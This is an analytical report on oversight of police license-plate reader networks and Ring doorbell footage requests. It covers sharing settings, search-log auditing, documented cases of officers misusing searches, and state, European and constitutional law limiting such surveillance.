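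That reply is consistent with the audit and shows why the controls made no difference. The accounts belonged to an approved Californian body, so neither the federal exclusion nor the state setting applied. According to a police statement in Local News Matters' *SFPD license cameras improperly accessed* (2026), no search mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, so the filter had no terms to block. The police added that neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the agencies involved. It is unclear what the agencies that were involved learned. Lew said in KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) that he did not know which searches had found a car or what the analysts had passed on.

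Still, 300 searches is far fewer than 1.6 million. The two figures cover different periods and the second audit may have missed some searches, but closing the direct route seems to have removed nearly all of the outside searches, leaving those that depend on people.

A more basic weakness is that the filter relies on the reason the officer types. It should block the Texas sergeant's search, which mentioned an abortion, from cameras in a state that bans such searches. But the same search would have gone through if the sergeant had typed "death investigation", the official description of the case. About a fifth of the searches EFF examined had reasons as vague as "investigation", which a filter cannot flag.

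Blocking also hides some evidence of attempted prohibited searches. Flock Safety says that prohibited queries are not logged on the cameras where the filter blocks them. If an officer types "immigration", gets no results and tries again with "investigation", the cameras' owner sees only the second search, which looks ordinary. A better filter would block the first attempt and report it to the owner.

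Filters work better against users who don't know the rules than against those who hide what they are doing. The analysts in the San Francisco case had entered the names of the agencies they were searching for, which is how the auditors caught them. A search form with a separate box for the requesting agency, which rejected any agency that state law excludes, could have stopped those searches and shown the analysts the rule. An officer trying to hide a search done as a favour could leave the box blank, so someone would still have to compare searches with case files. Flock announced new auditing and accountability controls in August 2026 (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*), but it is too early to know their effect.

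### How police get doorbell video from the company

An outside police force cannot search a neighbourhood by plate or name in Ring's system. It can ask owners for clips through Community Requests or make a demand to Ring, which provides different information depending on the kind of demand.

Ring's *Law Enforcement Legal Process Guidelines* set different rules for subpoenas and search warrants. A subpoena is a binding demand for information that usually involves no real review by a judge, and Ring answers one only with "non-content" information such as the customer's name, address and billing details. For a search warrant, a court must find probable cause and specify what police may obtain, and Ring may hand over video in response. Ring also promises to resist requests that are too broad, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city.

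Ring usually notifies the owner before it complies with a demand for footage, unless the law forbids this or there is clear evidence of illegal conduct involving its products. This gives the owner, but not the people in the video, a chance to object.

In an emergency, police can request footage from Ring without going to court. They fill in a form describing an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and Ring decides whether to believe it. *Amazon handed Ring footage to police without user consent* (Fortune, 2022) reports that Ring had made 11 emergency disclosures by July 2022, and that Amazon told Senator Markey it had made "a good-faith determination" each time. The company did not identify the cases, so nobody outside could assess its judgement. The power is defensible when someone has been kidnapped and a judge is hours away, but it lacks a review afterwards. This could be as simple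 as requiring police to show a court within a few days what they had told Ring. Under the current guidelines, Ring informs the owner after the disclosure unless it thinks notice would be dangerous or counterproductive.

Emergencies account for few disclosures compared with warrants. The table gives warrant figures from Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests* (2020), Ring's *Law Enforcement Information Requests in 2020* (2021) and, for a recent comparison, Arlo's *Transparency Report 1H 2026* (2026).

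| Company and period | Search warrants | Full response | Partial response | No response | Share that produced something |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, 2019 | 536 | 287 | 136 | 113 | 79% |
| Ring, 2020 | 1,610 | 830 | 146 | 634 | 61% |
| Arlo, January to June 2026 | 106 | 43 | 43 | 20 | 81% |

Warrants to Ring tripled in a year, while the share that produced anything fell. Ring may have become stricter, but "no response" also covers cases where a company had no matching records, and the figures do not separate the two. Of the 20 subpoenas to Arlo, 16 produced nothing, a much higher share than for warrants.

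The latest Ring figures to circulate in the press cover the first half of 2023. Gizmodo's *Amazon's Ring app will no longer make it easy for cops* reports that Ring received more than 2,000 government requests of all kinds in those six months and handed over video in 40% of cases, or at least 800 times. Ring has since added face recognition and changed its encryption, so these figures are dated. Anyone assessing Ring today should check its transparency page, *Law Enforcement Information Requests*, for newer figures and ask for the number of emergency disclosures separately.

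TAKE should reduce those numbers. Ring said in an earlier version of the guidelines that it could access any video recorded under a subscription. It now says it has no access to videos protected by TAKE or end-to-end encryption.

The encryption does not fully support this wording. Ring's cloud can decrypt a TAKE video for 24 hours, so if Ring refused to give police readable video during that time, it would be because of company policy. The guidelines do not explain what Ring would do with a warrant or a kidnapping report that arrived three hours after the recording. They also allow police to have data preserved for up to 180 days, but do not specify whether Ring would preserve the key as well as the file. Many officers would miss the 24-hour window anyway, because Ring needs at least two business days to verify a first-time user of its request system.

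When Senator Markey asked Amazon about biometric data, it referred him to the guidelines, which cover videos, customer-service calls and billing records but don't mention face templates. Templates may count as "content" that requires a warrant, since Ring defines content as data files in a customer's account. A regulator should get written confirmation that they do, because a template can remain after the key to the video it came from is gone.

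### Checking a network's real sharing settings

A councillor or auditor can check a plate-reader network's settings using records the department already has or can produce. It helps to ask for these records by name, because some Washington records officers seemed not to know how to find them.

1. Get the most detailed sharing report available, including the type of each organisation and the date sharing began. Yakima's police had two versions dated 19 May 2025. The detailed one listed the Border Patrol and Homeland Security Investigations, with sharing that began at 6.03 that evening. The shorter one listed neither.
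2. Look at the settings themselves and record whether national, statewide and distance-based search are on, camera by camera. Mountain View's nationwide setting affected a single camera, which a spot check of the others would have missed.
3. Get the network audit for the same month and cross off every approved agency. Ask the vendor to explain in writing how each of the remaining agencies got in.
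4. Get the organisation audit and compare how many networks the town's officers searched with how many the sharing report lists. Renton's report listed 91, but its officers' searches reached as many as 6,511. A gap like that suggests that some form of network search is on.
5. Identify approved agencies that search for others, such as regional intelligence centres. Ask each one whom it serves, and make access conditional on logging the name of the requesting agency.
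6. With the town lawyer's agreement, ask an agency that should have no access to search for a town-owned car that has just passed a camera. If the car comes up, the setting does not work, whatever the reports say.
7. Keep copies outside the vendor's system, and repeat the check every month and after each software update. Flock had no records from the months when Mountain View's camera was open to the country, so the city cannot find out whether any federal search returned a driver's location.

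## Logging searches and checking the logs

A list of approved users can't stop someone on it from running a search for a bad reason. In 2024 Marci Bakely, of Jefferson, Georgia, noticed that her former boyfriend always seemed to know where she had been. He was the police chief of another town, so he could search Flock's cameras without anyone's approval. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that he looked up her license plate and her teenage daughter's roughly 600 times.

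A search log limits misuse only if someone reads it and can tell improper searches from legitimate ones. Flock's audit log recorded the chief's searches for about 13 months, many of them between midnight and 4 a.m. State agents arrested him only after Bakely had asked a court for protection, and the chief died before trial.

### What a log should record

The Washington State Legislature's *Automated License Plate Reader Systems* (2026), which set the state's 21-day limit, also requires each log entry to show who searched, when, for which agency and for what purpose, along with what they entered, the case or call number, and where the cameras were. Agencies must also log every export.

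The log should also show who added each plate to a hot list and why, because an officer who adds a plate gets alerts about the car without running another search. According to a police report, a Florida deputy added a young actress to a watch list in a plate-reader system called Guardian, then nearly caused a head-on crash while speeding to stop her.

Officers can type the reason for a search or choose it from a list. Typed reasons are often useless. An advocacy group in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of searches by the city's police had a one-word reason, such as "drugs". But typed reasons also allowed EFF to find the searches about protests and Romani people, because officers had written what they were thinking.

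Since December 2025, Flock has required officers to choose an offence type from a list that draws on the FBI's crime-reporting categories. A typed reason is now optional unless the officer picks "Other" or the agency requires one (Thomas 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). The list makes searches easier to count and compare, but it would also have let the Texas sergeant choose an offence without mentioning an abortion. A reviewer would learn more from a form that required both an offence type and a typed reason.

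A case number is harder to invent than a reason, but only if the software checks it. Los Angeles officers used to type "investigation" in the case-number box, and the ACLU notes that an earlier Flock filter accepted "hehehe" as a search reason. Ideally, the software would look up the number in the department's records and reject it if it isn't there. Officers responding to an emergency may not have a case number yet, so they could enter the dispatcher's call number and add the case number later.

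### California's audit and its aftermath

In 2020 California's state auditor examined the plate-reader programmes of the Fresno and Los Angeles police and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriffs. State law required periodic audits, but none of the four agencies had audited its staff's searches. Fresno's plate-reader administrator thought the audits division was responsible, but the sergeant in charge of that division had never heard of the requirement. In Los Angeles, where 13,000 people had access, administrators had to ask a contractor to write a database query to see what anyone had searched for. Sacramento's users left both the case number and the reason blank in 66% of searches.

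The auditor also reviewed internal-affairs files from 2016 onward and found no cases of plate-reader misuse at any of the agencies. She was not reassured, because misuse could easily have gone unnoticed when nobody was checking.

The agencies soon improved on paper. Fresno carried out an audit in June 2021, and the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses* marks the recommendation "Fully Implemented". The auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 24 Responses* gives Los Angeles the same mark for a policy that specified what its logs must contain and provided for periodic audits.

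Later reviews were more critical. The Sacramento sheriff's office audited 100 searches from 2022, ten from each of ten days, and found a reason and case information for all of them, but noted that users could enter random characters as a case number. The Sacramento County Grand Jury's *Keep Your Eyes Off My Privacy!* (2024) called the office's audits cursory and unscheduled, and recommended quarterly checks and a yearly one by an outside body.

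In Los Angeles, the police Audit Division had issued only one report on plate readers by July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). Technology staff review search terms every month, but they don't document the results and are not looking for misconduct. Officers still enter case details in free-form boxes, which makes auditing much harder. The Audit Division's 2022 report found inactive accounts that were still open, so the department now closes accounts after 90 days without use.

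"Fully implemented" meant that an agency had written a policy or completed an audit, not that it would keep auditing. A councillor should ask when the last audit took place, how many searches it covered and when the next one is due.

### How officers were caught

By August 2026, the Post had counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers; 46 of the cases involved Flock. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Common Dreams reports that a database from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, covers more than 100 alleged cases of abuse. The table shows how some of the cases came to light, though several are still only allegations.

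| Agency | Alleged searches | How they came to light | Routine audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | About 600 | The chief told his former girlfriend, who later found the searches in released logs | No |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Nearly 180 | The targets looked up their own plates in released logs | No |
| Menasha, Wisconsin | Number not public | An ex-girlfriend complained to another police department | No |
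| Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands over several years | A reporter asked the sheriff's office about them | No |
| Georgetown, Indiana | Number not public | A Post reporter noticed a pattern in public data | No |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days | An audit found them | Apparently |
| Bibb County, Georgia, three deputies | Number not public | The sheriff credited Flock's auditing software | Yes |

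Most of the cases in the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* came to light because victims reported the officer, usually for a wider pattern of stalking. Internal investigations first uncovered only a few. The institute's more recent entries are somewhat more encouraging, though they make clear how the case came to light for only about 15 of the more than 60 cases from July 2025 to November 2026. Of those, six came from internal audits, five from reporters and four from victims' complaints.

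Kantra (2026) reports the Bibb County sheriff's explanation, which brings the number of audit cases to nine. Seven date from May 2026 or later, and Flock had released software that looks for suspicious patterns shortly before then. These numbers are small, and a department may be more willing to publicise a successful audit than a complaint it ignored, but automatic checks seem to be finding misuse that supervisors used to miss.

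David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the known cases "an infinitesimally small number". Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 officers would be about one in 3,000. But the 46 include only officers who were caught, and that number has grown as more people have started looking for cases.

It also matters who checks the logs, because the person in charge can be the one misusing the system. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's car several times a day and said that he was testing the system's reliability. The state's attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective with misconduct. The detective had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock. California's auditor objected that the people checking searches in Fresno and Marin were also users of the system. The reviewer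 should therefore report to someone outside the police chain of command and have no search account.

### How many searches to check

Suppose that one search in 1,000 is improper, and that a reviewer always recognises an improper search on reading its entry. If a share p of all searches is recognisably improper and the reviewer picks n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

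With 100 searches, that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With 3,000, it is about 95%.

Many improper searches look legitimate in the logs. According to the criminal complaint, the Menasha officer admitted labelling searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks. A reviewer would have had little reason to question any one of those entries. If only a tenth of improper searches look improper, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0001.

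| Searches checked | Chance of finding one if all look improper | Chance if a tenth look improper |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

At two minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 100 hours and 30,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Sacramento's clean result from 100 searches was weak evidence, because even if 3% of all its searches had been visibly improper, a random sample of 100 would have included none of them about one time in 20.

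Reviewers can do much better by looking for patterns, because officers who stalk someone tend to search repeatedly. If a town's officers run 100,000 searches a year, and 100 of those are improper searches by one officer for the same plate, that pair would rank near the top of a list of how often each officer searched for each plate, whatever reasons the officer gave. A detective following a suspect might rank just as high, but reviewers should be able to find the reason in the case file.

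Counting searches won't catch an officer who runs a single search as a favour. If someone borrows an account, counting also flags the account's owner instead of the borrower, though the owner could at least say that the searches were not theirs. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a borrowed account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Random checks still help find kinds of misuse that nobody has thought to count, such as Buford's residency checks. A small department could run the counts every week and read a random sample every month.

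### Flock's changes to its logs

In April 2026, Flock released Audit Assistance, software that flags repeated searches for one vehicle, searches by off-duty officers and searches for the same plate under different case numbers. Police in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged signs of misconduct. But the software was optional, and by August only a little over a third of agencies had turned it on.

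That month, Flock announced that the software would become compulsory for police by the end of 2026, as would case numbers, which had been optional since July 2025. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, adds that the system will lock out a user whose searches look abnormal until an administrator has reviewed them. Officers can skip the case number in an emergency, but the software will flag the search for review. Every user already has to confirm each login by a second method, which makes it harder to borrow an account. (Flock also cut its recommended retention period from 30 days to seven, although existing customers keep the period they have.)

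Langley had told Forbes the year before that it was not Flock's job "to police the police". He now says he had hoped lawmakers would make the optional controls mandatory, and that Flock acted because they hadn't. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project, which studies police oversight, welcomed the change but argued that the law should require case numbers so that the safeguard doesn't depend on one company. A chief who abuses the system and is also its administrator can get around the lockout by reviewing the alert and restoring the account.

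While Flock was strengthening checks within each agency, it also gave camera owners less information about searches by outsiders. On 9 December 2025 it told police that the network audit, which lists those searches, would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for, vehicle descriptions or typed reasons. The audit would still show the agency, date, offence type and an identification number for each search. In *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, an email to police customers, Colwell (2025) said the change was meant to protect officers and active investigations. By then, a website had begun collecting logs that agencies had released to the public.

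Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* includes a reply from one police department that dates the removal of names, plates and vehicle descriptions to 11 December. Flock has been inconsistent about whether typed reasons stay in the audits, since Thomas's post the day after the email said they would stay in both kinds. An auditor should check which fields a current export contains.

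Releasing unredacted search logs did endanger investigations. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that a handful of departments released logs without removing the plates, exposing millions of targets and many active investigations. A suspect could have looked up a plate and learned that police were searching for it. But agencies could have prevented this by redacting the public copy. Flock also took the details away from the police departments that own the cameras.

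Have I Been Flocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* describes how those departments now have to contact the searching agency and quote the identification number to learn what a search was for. In July 2025 an audit by Berkeley's police found outside searches with ICE and CBP in their labels, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026). An audit that shows only an offence type could easily miss such searches.

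Replacing each name and plate with a code would protect investigations without hiding patterns. If the same plate always had the same code, a camera owner could see that one officer had searched for the same car 200 times, but not whose car it was. Flock would need to generate the codes with a secret key. Otherwise, anyone could run every possible plate through the same calculation and match each code to its plate.

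### Should the public see the logs?

Released logs have exposed much of the known misuse, including the Milwaukee searches and three of the cases that reporters uncovered. The website Have I Been Flocked lets drivers check whether their plates appear in 337 million logged searches, but it doesn't show where their cars went.

Releasing the plate reads themselves is far more dangerous, because they show where a car went. In November 2025 a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that pictures from plate readers were public records. *Washington lawmakers want to regulate license plate readers* (Goldstein-Street, 2025) reports that the two cities in the case appealed, and that two others, Redmond and Lynnwood, suspended their programmes partly because of the ruling. Under such a ruling, a violent former partner could ask a city for every picture of someone's car without help from anyone in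 the police.

Washington's legislature responded in the 2026 law by exempting "automated license plate reader data" from public-records requests. The law defines this as what the system collects, such as plates, photographs, times and locations. The exemption does not cover search logs as a whole. The law separately defines "audit trail data" as information about who used the system, how and when, and no section exempts that from disclosure. It also requires agencies to partially redact unique identifiers "in any public disclosure" of the log, which would make little sense if the log were secret.

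MRSC's *Closing the Blinds* (2026), an analysis by a non-profit that advises Washington's local governments, likewise concludes that the logs fall outside the exemption but that agencies should redact any plate-reader data in them. Some details are less certain:

- The law doesn't define "partially". If an agency hides the last three digits of a plate, up to 1,000 plates could match, but a driver who suspects a particular officer might still recognise her own.
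- Officers' names probably stay public. The redaction rule applies to the "data elements" of a search, and the law lists the searcher's identity as a separate item. An agency could argue that a username is also a unique identifier.
- Wilfully sharing log data in breach of the law is a crime, so a cautious records clerk may redact more than necessary.

The law also weakens the argument of the five Washington cities that refused to release their network audits because nobody at the agency had reviewed them. Agencies must now obtain their vendor's log data and keep it for two years, so they can't easily claim it isn't theirs. The log must identify each searcher by name or username, which Flock's shortened network audit doesn't appear to do. A Washington agency should ask Flock for the missing fields before its first annual audit.

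### The 2021 audit of Ring

The Policing Project also carried out the 2021 civil rights audit of Ring's Neighbors app and its service for police, and said the audit had led Ring to make more than 100 changes. The most important was the switch from emailed police requests to public posts, a change EFF credits to public pressure.

Requests remained public when Community Requests replaced the old request tool, and owners can still refuse them. It is harder to check whether Ring has kept to its decision to stop forwarding residents' incident posts to the police, because forwarding a post would leave no public record.

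The audit examined Ring's service four years before Search Party and Familiar Faces existed. A new audit could start with Search Party, where Ring could publish how many searches people start and how many cameras each search covers. It could also look for accounts that repeatedly report missing dogs in different neighbourhoods, much as Flock's software looks for officers who repeatedly search for the same car.

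## Putting the limits into law

A company can withdraw a safeguard it volunteered, as Flock did when it removed most of the detail from its network audit with an email to its customers. A statute stays in force until legislators change it, but police departments have ignored plate-reader statutes too, and California has one of the longest records of this.

### California's 2015 law

California law bars an agency from selling or sharing plate data "except to another public agency, and only as otherwise permitted by law", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *License Plate Data Sharing Prompts California to Sue City* (2025). The law defines a public agency as the state, a city, a county or one of their offices, so an Arizona police department doesn't appear to qualify. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent guidance to that effect to police in 2023.

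Departments shared the data despite the law. Five agencies were sending it out of state in 2022, according to inewsource (2025). Jerry Hill, the former state senator who sponsored the law, said this was exactly what legislators had tried to prevent. San Francisco's 1.6 million outside searches and Mountain View's open camera became public later.

The law contained little to deter them. It leaves each agency to write its own list of authorised purposes, so a department can permit almost any use by adding it to its policy. It requires no reports to the state and sets no punishment for an officer who breaks it. Enforcement falls mainly to drivers, who can sue for at least $2,500 if someone knowingly breaks the law and harms them, but few of them learn who has searched for their car.

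In July 2026 a San Diego appeals court made those suits harder to win. Guillermo Mata had sued the Digital Recognition Network, the repossession industry's plate database, over its collection of drivers' data. The court held that collection alone is not harm (California Courts Newsroom, *San Diego appeals court finds license plate data collection alone not harm*, 2026). Mata could not rely on a "subjective belief" that the company had invaded his privacy (Law360, *Data Capture Alone Doesn't Violate Calif. License Plate Law*). In September, civil-liberties groups asked the state's Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that mass collection is the harm the law was meant to prevent (King, *ACLU California and EFF Ask California Supreme Court to Recognize the Harm*, 2026). If the ruling stands, a woman whose former partner tracked her with a plate reader could probably still sue, but a driver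 whose plate records only went to police in another state probably could not.

### The suit against El Cajon

On 3 October 2025 Bonta sued El Cajon, a city near San Diego, for sharing plate data with police in at least 26 other states. CalMatters (2025) explains that once data leaves California, police can use it in states with different policies on immigrants and reproductive care. El Cajon rejects Bonta's interpretation of the law.

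In the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Petition*, the California Attorney General asks the court to order the city to comply and to declare what the law means. The court set a hearing for February 2026. *The legal battle between El Cajon and CA AG Rob Bonta* (Coffey, 2026) reports that the case was still going on in late October, more than a year after the state filed it and over a decade after the legislature passed the law.

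A software setting appears to have worked faster. Have I Been Flocked, a campaign site that collects search logs, found a sharp drop in El Cajon's logged searches in April 2025 and linked it to Flock closing its national network to Californian agencies. Flock Safety (2026) dates its changes to California's sharing settings to between March and June 2025. But El Cajon could still approve out-of-state agencies one by one, and the state sued over the city's sharing six months after the drop.

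In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill to add random audits and a 60-day retention limit to the law, but the governor vetoed it. Sabalow (2026) reports in *'Don't Flock me'* that legislators were still debating new limits in August 2026.

### Washington's Driver Privacy Act

Washington's act, in force since 30 March 2026, bans any use of a plate reader that it does not list. Police may look for a vehicle that is stolen, linked to a missing or endangered person, involved in a felony or gross misdemeanor, or registered to someone wanted on a warrant for either. A gross misdemeanor carries up to 364 days in jail. Parking and transport agencies have their own short lists of permitted uses.

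The act also bans some uses whatever the officer's reason, including immigration enforcement, investigating protected health care such as abortion, and monitoring constitutionally protected activity such as a peaceful march.

Searches about noise or job applicants would fail this test. Buford's residency checks might pass, because making a false statement to a public servant is a gross misdemeanor in Washington, and a school officer who suspected a false address could argue that the search concerned an offence. A legislature that wants to exclude such searches would do better to list the crimes that justify a search.

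Some of the strictest rules limit where reads can come from. Agencies may not collect them at or immediately around schools, places of worship, courts, food banks, or buildings that provide protected health care or handle immigration matters. An agency needs a warrant based on probable cause to obtain reads from a private owner, such as a shop or a homeowners' association. A Washington sheriff therefore couldn't browse a hardware chain's cameras the way the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, could.

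An agency may open its system only to other Washington agencies that the act authorises. Vendors must leave outside sharing off by default, and may not change a system without the agency's "knowledge or explicit consent". The word "or" weakens this rule, because a vendor could argue that a line in a routine update email gave the agency knowledge.

The act provides several ways to punish a breach:

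- An officer who deliberately searches for an unlisted purpose commits a gross misdemeanor.
- Washington's courts may not admit information obtained through a knowing breach of the rules on use.
- Anyone injured by a breach can sue for damages, an injunction and legal costs, whether the offender is a vendor or a police department.
- A vendor's breach also counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer-protection law, which the attorney general can enforce.

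Agencies also had until 26 September to register their systems with the attorney general and certify that they comply. They may not use an unregistered system.

The ban on tainted evidence covers the section on permitted uses but not the separate section on sharing, and it doesn't bind federal courts. It makes an exception for damages suits brought under section 10, but that section sets the criminal penalties, and the right to sue is in section 11. A judge would probably read this as a drafting error. The word "injured" could cause more trouble if Washington's courts interpret it as narrowly as the San Diego court interpreted harm.

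### Oregon: suits against vendors

Oregon's governor signed *Senate Bill 1516* (2026) on 31 March, a day after Washington's act took effect. The Oregon law permits more uses than Washington's. It lets police identify vehicles used in any crime or in "violations", offences punishable only by a fine. It excludes traffic violations but also covers uninsured and unregistered vehicles, parking and access to secured areas. An officer might therefore have a lawful reason to search for a vehicle used to breach a noise ordinance.

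The two states also treat hot lists differently. Washington names the FBI's list of kidnapped and missing people and some state and missing-children databases. Oregon permits comparison with all of the FBI's national crime databases, which include the "Immigration Violator" records. But the Oregon act also forbids uses that conflict with the state's sanctuary laws, so to be safe an agency has to turn off matching against the immigration records.

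Oregon more carefully regulates searches that police run for other agencies. A police department may give an out-of-state or federal agency data relevant to a particular lawful purpose, but not unrestricted or ongoing access. It must log which agency asked and how many cameras the search covered. The vendor must report these searches every quarter and supply a wider audit every month, and the public must be able to see the results within two days. Under this rule, San Francisco residents could have learned of the analysts' searches within months.

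Enforcement is much narrower than in Washington. The plate-reader sections set no penalty for an officer who searches improperly and give drivers no right to sue the police. An individual can sue a vendor for damages only if the vendor misused data about them intentionally or through gross negligence. Anyone can ask a court to stop a vendor's improper access or disclosure, whether or not it affected them.

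Ky Fireside, an organiser who served on the bill's working group, doubted that many people could afford to use this right, since they would need strong lawyers willing to work for a share of the damages (Nanguneri, 2026, *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers*). The vendor Flock praised the law for setting rules while preserving the technology's use against crime. The law places no cap on the number of cameras and keeps most police uses lawful.

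Suppose a vendor turns on nationwide search for a town's camera without telling anyone, as happened in Mountain View. In Washington, the vendor would be violating its duties, and the attorney general could act without finding a victim. In Oregon, a resident could seek an order to turn the setting off. But to win damages, a driver would have to prove the vendor had been much more than careless.

The Oregon act also requires contracts to direct every outside demand for data to the police department instead of the vendor. If vendors comply, this closes the route that none of Flock's software controls covers, although a state contract term may not hold against a federal subpoena. The contracts must also require end-to-end encryption, which the act doesn't define. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a vendor's servers from searching plates. Fireside called the missing definition "the most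 dangerous part", because vendors have a strong incentive to choose a looser one.

Departments can put off these terms until they renew their existing contracts. They must follow the act's rules on use, logging and retention at once, but it's unclear whether the same is true of its rules on sharing. A councillor in Oregon should check the contract's end date before assuming that the whole law applies.

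### Virginia's two attempts

Virginia already had a general law on government records when a resident, Harrison Neal, learned that Fairfax County police had stored pictures of his license plate. The police kept license plate records for about a year, even for drivers nobody suspected of a crime. Neal argued that the law barred the police from collecting personal information without a clear need.

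In *Neal v. Fairfax County*, the state's Supreme Court agreed in 2018 that the reads were personal information. It sent the case back for a judge to decide whether the police were running an "information system", which the law defined as one containing a person's name or other identifying details. The judge found that they were and ordered them to stop storing reads of drivers who were not under suspicion. In 2020 the Supreme Court reversed that order because the plate-reader system did not itself identify anyone. To get from a plate to its owner, an officer had to leave the plate-reader program and search a separate database.

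An officer can do this in moments, which makes the distinction seem artificial to a driver. But the court was applying a definition the legislature wrote in the 1970s, before police had networked plate readers. The ruling let police continue mass collection even though the law protected the data they collected.

Virginia's 2025 act avoids this problem by regulating plate readers by name. Police may use them only to investigate suspected crimes, find missing or endangered people and trafficking victims, and receive alerts about wanted people and stolen vehicles. The act keeps most data sharing inside the state and makes deliberate misuse a crime.

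| | California, 2015 | Virginia, 2025 | Washington, 2026 | Oregon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Each agency writes its own | Listed | Listed | Listed, including minor violations |
| Sharing outside the state | Barred, according to the attorney general | Barred in most cases | Barred unless a court proceeding requires it | Particular records allowed, standing access barred |
| Warrant to search an agency's own reads | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
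| Penalty for an officer's improper search | None in the act | Criminal | Criminal | None in the plate-reader sections |
| Who can sue | People harmed | No express right for drivers | People injured; the state can sue vendors | Individuals can sue vendors |

Virginia's crime commission found better compliance with the retention limit in 2026 but couldn't establish whether agencies obeyed the rest of the act. Some officials don't know enough about their own systems to say whether they are obeying the sharing rule. When a resident asked how the College of William & Mary shared its Flock data, the campus police chief put the question to the company. Flock sent him prepared talking points that did not directly answer it, according to *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests* (Falayi, 2026). The college called the exchange standard.

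### Three older tests in Europe

Germany has charged heavy lorries to use its motorways since 2005. Cameras on gantries photograph vehicles to check that lorries have paid, and the toll law limits the data to that purpose. Before the system was running, a local court let police use toll data to look for a stolen lorry. Legislators responded in 2004 by adding a rule that nobody may transfer, use or seize the data under any other law.

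Politicians have since tried several times to open German toll data to police. Wolfgang Schäuble proposed giving detectives access when he became interior minister in 2005, and one of his successors raised the idea again during coalition talks in 2013. The strongest argument for access came in 2017, when Austrian toll records helped police identify a lorry driver who had murdered two women, one of them in Germany. The same investigators could not use German toll data. Some politicians again called for a change, but the law still barred access in 2025.

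The German clause has lasted because it rules out in advance any permission police might claim under another law. California's law, by contrast, permits sharing "as otherwise permitted by law", so an agency can look for permission elsewhere. The German clause protects only the toll data, though. In 2021 the German parliament gave police a separate power to use their own plate readers to search for suspects.

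A tax dispute in the Netherlands tested whether an agency needs specific permission for a second use. Employees there can avoid tax on a company car by declaring that they drive it no more than 500 kilometres a year for private purposes. The tax authority checked these declarations against police camera reads, which showed where the cars had been and when.

The Supreme Court ruled in February 2017 that collecting and keeping such records systematically interfered with drivers' private lives. The tax authority had relied on its general duty to assess and collect taxes, but the court held that this was too vague and that the interference needed a specific basis in law. The authority could not use the records as evidence.

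Dutch drivers were better placed to sue than Californians are. They knew about the second use because the tax authority had to produce the camera records to defend its tax demands, and those demands meant they had money at stake. A driver whose name never comes up in a case doesn't know about the second use and has no incentive to sue.

London's experience was the opposite of Germany's. Its congestion-charge cameras began reading plates in 2003 to find drivers who had not paid to enter the centre. After two failed car bombings there in 2007, the home secretary signed a certificate exempting the cameras from parts of data-protection law. This let the Metropolitan Police receive the plate reads in bulk and in real time for counter-terrorism.

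A bombing attempt is a good reason to look for a car, and the government announced the change publicly, but police access did not stay limited to terrorism. In 2014 the mayor, Boris Johnson, consulted the public on letting police use the cameras to investigate ordinary crime, and he later approved it. His successor, Sadiq Khan, extended access to the cameras of the enlarged low-emission zone in 2022. Data-protection law restricted reuse of these records throughout, but its exceptions let officials widen the purpose without a new act of Parliament.

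### When tracking becomes a search

None of the four American states in the table requires police to get a warrant to search their own reads. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, may still require one, depending on whether looking up a car's past movements counts as a "search."

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the US Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they followed a car with the help of a radio beeper, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), it ruled against police who had tracked a car by GPS for four weeks, mainly because they had attached the device to the car. Five of the nine justices also suggested that such long tracking could be a search even without physical intrusion.

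*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) took up that suggestion for mobile phones. Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations, an average of 101 a day, and the court called this a search because it revealed the whole of his movements. In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* applied similar protection to a much shorter period. Investigators of a bank robbery had demanded Google's records of phones near the scene. The dispute was over a few hours of data, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). The court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, even when a company holds them and police want only a limited period, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) explains.

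A plate reader records a car only when the car passes it. The main dispute is whether enough separate sightings add up to the kind of record that *Carpenter* protects.

### The Norfolk case

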